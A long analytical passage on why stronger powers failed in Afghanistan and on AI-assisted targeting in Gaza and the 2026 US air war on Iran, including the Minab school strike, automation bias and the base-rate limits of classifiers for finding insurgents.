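### Strongmen and stolen money

American planners assumed that Afghans would support a government that gave them security, services and fair courts, and that the Taliban would then lose their following. But the Americans' first allies were militia commanders from earlier wars, many of whom had grown rich from the drug trade or committed atrocities. The United States paid and armed them because they knew the country and would fight the Taliban.

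These men used American power against their own rivals. SIGAR quotes Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours in Afghanistan, as saying that Gul Agha Sherzai, a governor of Kandahar, got the coalition to attack many people he simply wanted out of the way. Sherzai called them Taliban, and the coalition believed him. According to Carter, this drove people into the insurgency. American troops had good weapons and could find the men Sherzai named, but they could not independently check what he told them. When his accusations were false, raids that seemed selective to the troops hit the wrong people.

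Better intelligence would have exposed some of these lies, but it would not have changed the decision to support Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar widely accused of torture and murder. American officials knew about the accusations but continued to fund and train his men because he kept the Taliban out. Generals continued to visit him until the Taliban killed him in 2018.

Aid money also strengthened people who had no interest in good government. From 2009 the American military called money a weapons system, and often judged commanders by how much they spent on local projects. In 2010 Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, almost failed because insiders had taken about $982 million in fraudulent loans. Karzai's brother was one of the main beneficiaries. That July, Afghan investigators arrested an aide to Karzai after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe, and Karzai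 had him released within hours. The New York Times reported that the CIA had been paying the aide, so one American agency may have been funding him while others were helping to prosecute him.

In 2020 foreign grants covered nearly 76 per cent of Afghan public spending. A government funded this way has to please its donors and the commanders who can bring it down, but it can survive for some time without pleasing taxpayers. Only about 10 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election, partly because the Taliban threatened voters. The count took five months, and in March 2020 the two leading candidates, Ashraf Ghani and Abdullah Abdullah, held rival inaugurations in Kabul.

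The intervention improved some Afghans' lives. Average income rose from $117 in 2001 to $669 in 2012, and millions of children started school, including girls the Taliban had kept out. But much of the growth depended on foreign spending, and income fell as the foreigners left. Even Afghans who valued the new schools could see little reason to risk their lives for the officials who ran their district.

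### Taliban courts

Farmers with land disputes often found the Taliban more useful than the state, because government courts were slow and judges expected bribes. SSRC's *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan* adds that the courts gave legal cover to strongmen who had taken property by force, and that Western troops repeatedly bypassed Afghan law in their operations.

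The Taliban set up hundreds of courts in the countryside. Adam Baczko, a social scientist who did extensive field research on them for *The Taliban Courts in Afghanistan*, describes them as one of the few predictable things in rural Afghans' lives. They were cheap and decided cases quickly according to Islamic law. Armed men enforced the verdicts, so a rich landowner could not simply pay to have a judgment ignored.

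*The Politics of the Taliban's Shadow Judiciary, 2003-2013*, by Antonio Giustozzi and Adam Baczko, reports that the Taliban's courts relied heavily on coercion and that some Afghans complained about hasty trials and a weak appeals system. It also reports that people often welcomed the way the Taliban settled disputes and dealt with ordinary crime. Clear rules and some supervision of fighters allowed the Taliban to use less violence, which gave people less reason to resist.

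Grasse, Sexton and Wright, in *Courting Civilians During Conflict*, suggest that rebel courts can help an insurgency by making it seem more legitimate, making it easier to coerce people, and creating a group with an interest in continued rebel rule. A man who wins a field in a Taliban court has reason to fear the government's return, whatever he thinks of the Taliban. The courts gave the Taliban some legitimacy in the sense used here, because people brought disputes to them voluntarily, but the courts also produced obedience that had little to do with belief.

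The United States could not easily have copied this. It had tried to build a formal, Western-style court system, partly because it did not want to endorse traditional settlements that violated women's rights. The new courts were often no better for women. Human Rights Watch estimated in 2013 that half the women in Afghan prisons were there for "moral crimes", which could include running away from a violent husband.

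### Islam and occupation

Carter Malkasian, a historian who advised American commanders in Afghanistan, thinks bad government and Pakistani help only partly explain the Taliban's success. In *The American War in Afghanistan*, published a month before Kabul fell, he argues that the Taliban also had a cultural advantage. He considers Islam and resistance to foreign occupation central to Afghan identity. The Taliban could claim to be fighting for both, but the government could not because it depended on non-Muslim foreign troops. Its soldiers usually outnumbered the Taliban and had better equipment, but they were less willing to die.

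Some American officials thought so at the time. In 2014, the year he became ambassador, Michael McKinley told a closed State Department meeting that he did not think the war was about money or jobs. The American Conservative's *Learning the Lessons of Afghanistan* quotes him as saying, "The Taliban are fighting for something larger."

The argument explains much about why the Taliban fought, but it accounts less well for when they did. The Taliban were just as Islamic in 2001, when foreign aircraft were bombing them, yet many of their fighters changed sides or went home within weeks. Something must have made resistance more attractive later, and the conduct of the strongmen is a likely cause. Many Afghans also fought hard for the government for years, even if fewer were willing to by 2021. In January 2019 President Ghani said that 45,000 members of the security forces had died since he took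 office in September 2014, which is more than 10,000 a year. The introduction to an ISSF roundtable on books about the war contrasts one reviewer's longer view of the country's past with a "narrow reading of Afghan history" in Malkasian's work.

### Whose violence people forgave

If identity matters as much as Malkasian thinks, Afghans should have judged foreign soldiers and the Taliban differently for the same kind of harm. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) tested this with a survey in Pashtun areas, where the Taliban drew most of their support. In early 2011, local interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages, after negotiating access with elders, militia commanders and the Taliban.

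Asking villagers whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous, and many would have lied. The researchers therefore asked about four reforms that both the Taliban and the foreign forces had publicly supported, such as building new prisons to relieve overcrowding. They randomly assigned men to three groups. One heard only the proposal, another heard that it came from the Taliban, and the third heard that it came from foreign forces. If men liked a proposal more when they thought the Taliban had made it, the difference measured support for the Taliban. The interviewers also asked whether either side had harmed the man or his family.

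| Who caused the harm | Support for foreign forces | Support for the Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign forces | Much lower | Much higher |
| The Taliban | No clear change | Slightly lower |

In their earlier working paper, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) found that harm by foreign forces raised support for the Taliban more than harm by the Taliban raised support for foreign forces. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of opinion about the reforms. The margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.81, so the gap could be very small or very large.

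The researchers explain the result by a bias that psychologists have found in many other settings. People tend to blame circumstances when their own group causes harm and bad character when outsiders do. The same bias could have affected the survey answers. A man who already favoured the Taliban might have blamed the coalition for a death whose cause was unclear, in which case his support would explain the harm he reported, not the reverse. The survey also left out women and areas where other ethnic groups predominated.

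Even so, the result helps explain why the Taliban survived despite their brutality. They caused at least 80 per cent of civilian casualties in the years after 2008, according to United Nations figures cited in a research summary by Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014). Many American officers expected this to turn people against the Taliban. In Iraq, insurgent attacks did fall after insurgents killed civilians. The outcomes may have differed because Sunni Iraqis who turned on al-Qaeda could cooperate with Americans who were protecting them from a common enemy, while many rural Pashtuns had no such reason to change sides.

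Compensation and apologies seem to have helped. Among men harmed by foreign forces, those the coalition later approached to make amends were much less favourable to the Taliban than the others, though they were a small and possibly unusual group. General aid did less. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai ran an experiment with 2,597 young people in Kandahar whom they considered at risk of joining the insurgency. Vocational training improved their livelihoods a little but hardly affected which side they supported, and cash payments did not raise their incomes.

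### From Doha to Kabul

By 2018 the United States aimed to leave on acceptable terms. President Donald Trump's administration opened talks with the Taliban without the Afghan government, and the two sides signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February 2020. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to start talks with other Afghans. The Taliban stopped attacking American troops but kept attacking Afghan ones.

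The agreement also called for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. The Afghan government, which had not signed it, agreed to free them only after the United States threatened to cut aid, according to Michigan Public (2022). Most of the men returned to the war despite promising not to. Many had been commanders, so they could quickly gather their old fighters.

American airstrikes had been the Afghan army's greatest advantage. The United States carried out 7,423 in 2019, more than in any other year since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials said their forces had been regaining territory. After the Doha agreement, the Americans restricted the strikes. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), Afghan forces could not replace the strikes because the United States had built an army much like its own, which needed aircraft, skilled mechanics and an elaborate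 supply system. The Afghan air force could not have run itself until at least 2030. The foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft left in May 2021, and fewer aircraft could fly. The army also relied on those aircraft to carry food and ammunition to remote bases, so garrisons ran short of both.

The Afghan army was much smaller than it looked. In July 2021 President Joe Biden said it had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. The 300,000 included police and many men who did not exist, because officers invented soldiers and kept their pay. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister before the collapse, later estimated that the true number was at most 40,000 to 50,000. That may be too low, but the official records were clearly unreliable. On 14 August, with most of the country in Taliban hands, the payroll system still listed 112,924 police and showed 93.5 per cent of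 them on duty.

Many garrisons surrendered by agreement. Taliban commanders sent elders or relatives to offer soldiers safe passage, sometimes with money, if they gave up their weapons. The offers became harder to refuse as more districts accepted them, since a garrison that fought on could expect neither supplies nor rescue. By mid-July the Taliban held about half of Afghanistan's districts.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen quickly. Suppose the first of ten garrisons will surrender once the Americans leave, the second once one other garrison has surrendered, the third once two have, and so on. When the Americans leave, all ten surrender, although nine of them would have kept fighting if the first had held. If the second garrison had been slightly more confident and waited for two surrenders, only the first would have surrendered. Small differences in confidence, which counts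 of soldiers and weapons do not measure, can therefore decide whether an army holds or collapses.

Ghani made matters worse by repeatedly replacing commanders, often with loyalists, and he had no workable plan for fighting without the Americans. Many Afghan leaders had not believed the United States would leave. Zaranj, a provincial capital in the south-west, fell on 6 August without a fight. On 15 August Ghani fled by helicopter, and the Taliban entered Kabul. American troops held the airport for another two weeks to evacuate foreigners and Afghans. A suicide bomber there killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans.

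In an interim report of May 2022, SIGAR called the American decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the Afghan army's collapse. The final report kept the emphasis on withdrawal but added that the American and Afghan governments had left the army vulnerable by failing over 20 years to create a force that could support itself. The Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions. Withdrawal was enough to bring the army down in 2021 because of these earlier failures.

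### Whether the war could have been won

The United States set aside $144.7 billion for reconstruction between 2001 and the withdrawal, including almost $90 billion for Afghan security forces, and spent another $763 billion on fighting. In the final chapter of its 2025 report, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) concluded that the stable democracy reconstruction was meant to build may never have been achievable, whatever strategy the United States chose and however much it spent. It also warned against assuming that better techniques can make up for "fundamental flaws in a mission's premise".

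Several former officials agreed. Richard Boucher, a former assistant secretary of state, said the strategy had been flawed all along. William Wood, ambassador from 2007 to 2009, remembered feeling even in his early days that "we were kidding ourselves". Malkasian said that by 2012 very few people thought the United States could defeat the insurgency and leave the Afghan government fully in control. They were speaking after the collapse, when it was easy to remember having had doubts. McKinley admitted that when he and others discussed the possibility five years earlier, only a minority of officials expected the government to fall.

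Others blamed the invasion of Iraq for taking away troops, drones and attention when the Taliban were weakest. General David Barno, who commanded in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, thought the result would have been very different without it. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, doubted this because the Americans already there were doing harm by backing abusive strongmen. More troops doing the same would probably have made more enemies. They might have reduced the need for strongmen, but only if American commanders had wanted to do without them.

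The most serious challenge to SIGAR's pessimism comes from former officials who thought a few thousand troops could have stayed for decades, as in South Korea, and kept the government in power, a smaller aim than making Afghanistan a prosperous democracy. Hugo Llorens, who ran the American embassy in 2017, called such a presence affordable, and James Mattis, a former defence secretary, favoured a withdrawal over a generation. Between 2015 and 2019, only around 20 American service members died in Afghanistan each year. If confidence held Afghan garrisons together, a small force with aircraft and mechanics could have had an effect far out of proportion to its size.

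The record of those years offers mixed support. With roughly 8,000 to 14,000 American troops in the country, the government kept every major city except Kunduz, which it briefly lost in 2015. But by the American military's own count, the share of districts the government controlled or influenced fell from 72 per cent in late 2015 to about 54 per cent in late 2018. McKinley called this an "eroding stalemate". He also objected to the phrase "low-casualty war", since Afghans were dying in huge numbers. The Taliban had stopped attacking Americans in 2020 only because the Americans had promised to leave. If American troops had stayed past the deadline, they would have been back at war with a stronger enemy, and Biden might have had to send more.

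A small force could probably have prevented the collapse of August 2021 and perhaps held Kabul for several more years. The evidence is much weaker that the government would have used that time to learn to survive on its own, which it had failed to do in the previous 20 years. The United States would have been paying to keep the government in place with no clear end, and American support for that depended on Afghans continuing to suffer nearly all the deaths.

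Congress has asked another body, the Afghanistan War Commission, to examine the main decisions of the war. By the end of July 2026 its staff had interviewed 307 people, including cabinet members from all four administrations. But the Afghanistan War Commission (2026) reported in August that it was still waiting for important records, including the last American commanders' advice about the withdrawal. These records may show what the generals expected a small force to achieve and what they thought it would cost. The commission's co-chairs, Chaudhary and Jackson (2026), have obtained an extra year, so the final report is now due in August 2027.

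## Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026: wars fought with AI targeting

Raven Sentry warned analysts in Afghanistan about likely attacks but did not propose targets to bomb. Israel used software to propose targets in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did the same in the air war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Both states hit targets much faster than they could have with human analysts alone. By early December 2026, neither had achieved its main political aims.

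The war in Gaza was an irregular war, in which Hamas fighters used tunnels and hid among more than two million civilians. The war in Iran was an asymmetric war between states. No American army occupied Iran, so that war provides no evidence about telling guerrillas from farmers or keeping a host government in power. It can still show whether a weaker enemy gives in when the stronger side finds and destroys targets very quickly.

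### Targeting software in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force, bring the hostages home and make sure Gaza could not threaten Israel again.

In earlier Gaza wars, the Israeli air force had run short of targets. The AI system Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") helped by combining intelligence from many sources and recommending buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The American defence analyst John Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026) that AI guided the bombing of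 Gaza "to a significant degree".

Another system, Lavender, proposed people as targets. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an April 2024 report in the magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using evidence such as whom they contacted and how often they changed phones. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

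Officers still had to approve each strike. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although a check of a sample had found the system wrong about one time in ten. Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. The officers said the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

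The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. If their account is right, many civilians died because the limits that commanders set allowed it, not because of mistakes in the list. Even a perfectly accurate list would not have saved a militant's neighbours if the army was willing to destroy the whole building to kill him.

### Hamas after the ceasefire

Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and destroyed much of its arsenal. But in January 2025 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. The new fighters had less training, but Israel, like Westmoreland in Vietnam, was not exhausting the supply of recruits.

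A ceasefire began in October 2025 under a 20-point plan from President Trump. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. Hamas released the last 20 living hostages within days. Israeli troops had rescued only eight hostages alive during the war, and most of the others who came home alive were freed in negotiated exchanges. Israel kept control of just over half of Gaza, and Hamas gunmen went back to policing the rest.

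The plan required Hamas to disarm. *Board of Peace reaches agreement on Hamas disarmament, Trump says* (Ruthven, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Board of Peace, the international body Trump set up to oversee the ceasefire, had reached a deal on disarmament. Hamas would give its weapons to a committee of Palestinian administrators, which would also take over the government of Gaza. Israel would withdraw once Hamas had fully disarmed.

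Almost four months later, disarmament had not started, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*. The Board blamed both sides. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior adviser to the Board, complained that Israel had not signed the agreement an international force needed to enter Gaza. He also complained that Netanyahu seemed to be choosing the "no way" over the easy way or the hard way. Meanwhile, Israel was killing Hamas members in targeted strikes almost every day.

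At the end of November Israel approved the force but still refused to let the Palestinian committee into Gaza, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*, for the campaigning site Antiwar.com. Hamas repeated that it would honour the deal. It risks little by promising this while the committee that is supposed to collect the weapons is outside Gaza, so the promise is weak evidence that Hamas would disarm.

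Israel has therefore achieved part of what it wanted. The hostages are home, and Hamas is much weaker than in 2023. In June, a person familiar with the diplomacy, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *When will Hamas disarm under Gaza peace plan?*, said Hamas controlled less of Gaza than before. But Hamas still has its weapons, and no other Palestinian government has replaced it. Software could help Israel find Hamas's commanders and buildings, but replacing Hamas required Israel to accept another Palestinian authority, and Israel was still keeping the proposed one out of Gaza.

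### Maven in the air war on Iran

When Trump announced the attack on Iran, he said the United States would destroy the country's missiles and navy and prevent it from getting a nuclear weapon. He also told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished. A week later he demanded unconditional surrender.

American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a way of searching drone footage for militant hideouts, and by 2026 it did much more. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the main steps:

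1. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It produced lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranked them by importance.
3. For each target, it suggested which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapons.
4. After a strike, it reviewed the damage reports and produced a new list within minutes.

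Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had been part of the system since late 2024 and helped generate and rank the targets. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military work because the company would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also brought in other AI companies.

Human officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. They also decided what kinds of target to ask for, while political leaders decided the war's aims and pace. Researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. An officer who sees a neat list with exact coordinates may assume someone has already verified it.

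Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that the pace of the first day was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The main published figures cover different periods:

| Period | Reported figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 targets | Kane and Chaudhry |
| Opening weeks | About 500 targets a day | Arquilla |
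| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day | The White House, cited by Klare |

These figures are compatible if the pace slowed. At 500 a day, American forces would have hit 10,500 targets in three weeks, leaving about 2,500 for the remaining 17 days. Some reports describe the 13,000 as strikes and others as targets, but a large target may take several strikes.

Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, there were just under three minutes to consider each one. That would be the review time only if one person checked every target in turn, day and night. Twenty teams working at once would have had almost an hour for each target. But the Air Force's longer-term goal is 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave even 20 teams with 72 seconds for each.

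### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, Associated Press, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian authorities said 168 people died, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The judiciary's news agency reported that at least 110 schoolchildren died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted at least 156 dead, most of them children.

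Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", without giving evidence. ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and Bellingcat authenticated a video of one hitting the area next to the school. By 11 March, The New York Times had reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible.

The school had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects Iran's regime. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the site as military.

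The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it. The headline is misleading, because the review found three kinds of failure:

- **Old data.** An image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main military database.
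- **Too few people to check.** Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, fell from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on Maven.** Some Central Command staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

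Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

Early reports had blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared recent satellite images with earlier ones. The later findings do not really contradict this. The false record was many years old and did not originate with Maven, but the staff relied on Maven for a check it was not doing. They also had less time to do the check themselves after an order in the last days of February for a very large attack.

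Better software could probably have prevented this strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a suggestion that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to examine. Ten people with time to look could have done the same. The United States had the information it needed to spare the school, but its leaders had chosen to cut the staff responsible for using it.

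The United Nations mission concluded that the strike and another, which killed 22 people in and around a sports complex in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that even the preliminary American findings showed that the strike violated the laws of war, because an army must take all feasible precautions to verify a target. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the nearly finished review until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

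### What the war on Iran achieved

The first day of bombing killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had been Iran's supreme leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. The Cipher Brief describes how the Revolutionary Guard and other security bodies presented themselves as defenders of a nation under attack. No uprising succeeded. The Taliban had also survived the killing of their leader in 2016, and a state with an army and a bureaucracy is probably even harder to break by killing its leader.

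Iran could also still fight. By the time the first ceasefire took hold on 8 April, it had launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). These attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. In September the Pentagon reported to Congress that stocks of important munitions were depleted and that American bases and intelligence equipment had been extensively damaged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war has caused supply-chain bottlenecks in Pentagon, report finds*.

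Iran's most effective weapon was the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. Iran restricted traffic there after the attack began. Iran and the United States reached an interim deal in June, but within days they were arguing over whether Iran could charge ships a toll. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in August that the ceasefire had broken down, that talks had made no progress and that the United States said it could blockade Iran indefinitely.

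In early December, crossings of the Strait of Hormuz by ships with their tracking signals on were 6 per cent of the prewar average of about 138 a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Some ships probably cross with their signals off, so actual traffic is likely higher.

Reopening a shipping lane by bombing is hard, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose air strikes destroy 90 per cent of Iran's launchers and boats, and attacks on ships fall from ten a week to one. At the prewar level of about 970 crossings a week, the risk to each ship would be roughly one in 1,000, which most owners might accept. But if only about 60 ships a week were sailing, the risk would be one in 60. Most owners would then stay away, which would keep the risk high for those who did sail. Once most ships have left, Iran needs very few weapons to keep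 the strait nearly empty.

| American aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles and navy | Severe damage, but Iran still attacks ships and American forces |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Severe damage to nuclear sites; no lasting settlement |
| A new government chosen by Iranians | The regime survives under Khamenei's son |
| Unconditional surrender | Iran sets conditions of its own |
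| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Very little visible traffic |

Damage to buildings leaves much about Iran's nuclear programme uncertain. International inspectors estimated that in June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Bombing can bury the uranium, but the United States would need inspectors or troops on the ground to account for it.

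The strait was open before the war. The American attack created the need to reopen it, much as the invasion of Iraq created the insurgency there. Reopening the strait is also a compliance aim, because it requires Iran to stop threatening ships. In November Iran told Washington that it would not restore normal shipping until the Americans met its demands, including an end to the blockade, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, put the number of conditions at seven.

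Each side is now waiting for the other to give up. The blockade has significantly reduced Iran's oil exports, according to the 4 December *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) from UANI, a group that campaigns against the Iranian regime. High energy prices made the war unpopular in the United States. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that both Trump and Vice-President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November elections. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, sees the unequal stakes that Mack described, since the war threatens the Iranian regime's existence but not America's. Iran is therefore likely to accept more pain, though we can't infer from this how much pain the blockade is causing.

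### Destroyed targets and strategic failure

American officials have mostly judged the campaign by what it destroyed. In April, the White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". On this view, hitting new targets within minutes of finding them stopped Iran from repairing its forces, and a country with fewer missiles, factories and radars is less dangerous whoever governs it.

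This is a reasonable way to judge the brute-force aims. If Iran needed years to rebuild its missile industry, that would be a real gain for Israel and the United States, even if the same regime rebuilt it. But the count measures damage on the day of the strike, so it leaves out Iran's repairs and the cost of a closed strait.

Arquilla argues that strategic air power, the use of air attacks on an enemy's homeland to win a war directly, failed again in Iran even with AI's help. He groups the campaign with earlier failures from Korea and Vietnam to Iraq. He notes that in Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out under several weeks of strategic bombing and fell only when aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. He expects AI to matter more in that supporting role and points to Ukraine, where drones can complete an attack on their own when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

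His historical examples are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He concedes that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo in 1999, which was the political aim of that war. Asking whether air power has won alone is a demanding test, because a single kind of force rarely wins a war. But the test is fair in Iran, where the United States demanded unconditional surrender and chose to rely on air and naval power without sending an army.

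Others think the United States used air power badly. Michael Schmitt, a military law scholar, argues that the United States failed to exploit the pace and scale of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to recover and adapt (summarised in Small Wars Journal, 2026). An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that more intense bombing would not have helped, because planners had treated Iran's missiles and drones as a nuisance and had no serious plan to stop them disrupting the region. Schmitt's argument may explain why Iran still had so much left to fire, but he also accepts that air power is poorly suited to removing a threat to shipping, because even a small threat keeps ships away.

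AI seems to have done most of what the military asked of it, except for a check at Minab that some staff wrongly expected it to make. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven ranked targets by military importance but did not assess whether destroying them would bring down the regime or make it open the strait.

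Dan Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes a British practice in which a legal adviser says whether the law would allow a strike and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike may still anger people whose help a settlement needs. Asking this about each target in Iran might have prevented some harm, but it would not have settled the larger question of what the United States would do if Khamenei died and the regime stayed in power.

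## What superhuman AI could change in the fighting and its cost

The wars from Vietnam to Iran point to five main causes of failure, and most of the failures had several of them at once.

| Cause | Example | What the stronger side lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The army could not find the fighters | American patrols in Vietnam | Information |
| The enemy controlled its own losses | Communist units in Vietnam, which started most of the fights | A way to reach an enemy who was avoiding battle |
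| The intervener's public tired of the war | France in Algeria | Lower costs or more patience |
| The aim needed compliance | Iraq after Saddam's fall | Other people's willingness to change their behaviour |
| The host government lacked legitimacy | Afghanistan | A government that people would obey without constant force |

The first three concern the fighting and its cost, so better machines could affect them directly. Compliance and legitimacy depend much more on what the population wants.

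### Finding the fighters

Suppose a province has 1,000,000 adults, 10,000 of them insurgents. The army has a classifier, a program that uses data about people to label each one as an insurgent or not. It correctly labels 99 per cent of insurgents and 99 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,900 insurgents, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000 adults, which is another 9,900 people, so half the people flagged are not insurgents.

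Cutting the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people the program flags, matters a great deal, but the result also depends on how many insurgents there are.

| Insurgents among 1,000,000 adults | False-alarm rate | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

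In the last row, the army has already removed nine-tenths of the insurgents, and half the people on its list are again innocent. An army that is winning needs a steadily better classifier to keep its list as reliable as before.

American intelligence tried something similar in Pakistan. The National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation that later leaked, describes a program that searched phone records for terrorist groups' couriers by looking at how people travelled and whom they contacted. The slides, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* reproduces, give a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent if the agency was willing to miss half the couriers. The agency had records on 55 million phone users, so this would have meant about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

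The program had only seven known examples to learn from. Slides posted by the digital rights group EFF (2015) show that analysts looked for more examples in intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel. The slides also labelled an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group because of his trips to Peshawar and Lahore. A reporter who interviews militants may well have travel patterns similar to a courier's.

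Superhuman AI could probably do far better. No human staff could properly investigate 99,000 people, but thousands of copies of an AI system could work at once, each spending weeks on one person's movements, money and contacts. This would rule out most of the false alarms. Of the five causes, the inability to find fighters looks the easiest for AI to remove.

### What accuracy cannot fix

Even if an AI system could show exactly what each person had done, the army would still have to decide who counts as an insurgent. Suppose that, besides the 10,000 fighters, another 90,000 adults sometimes give them food, money or warnings, many because they are afraid to refuse. If the army treats these helpers as insurgents, one adult in ten is an enemy. If it leaves them alone, the fighters keep getting this help.

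People also change sides. A perfect list of Sunni insurgents in Iraq in early 2006 would have included many of the men who joined the Sons of Iraq over the next two years. If American troops had killed everyone on that list, they would have lost the people who later told them where al-Qaeda had hidden its bombs. A system that could predict who was ready to change sides would have been more useful to Petraeus than one that could only identify enemies.

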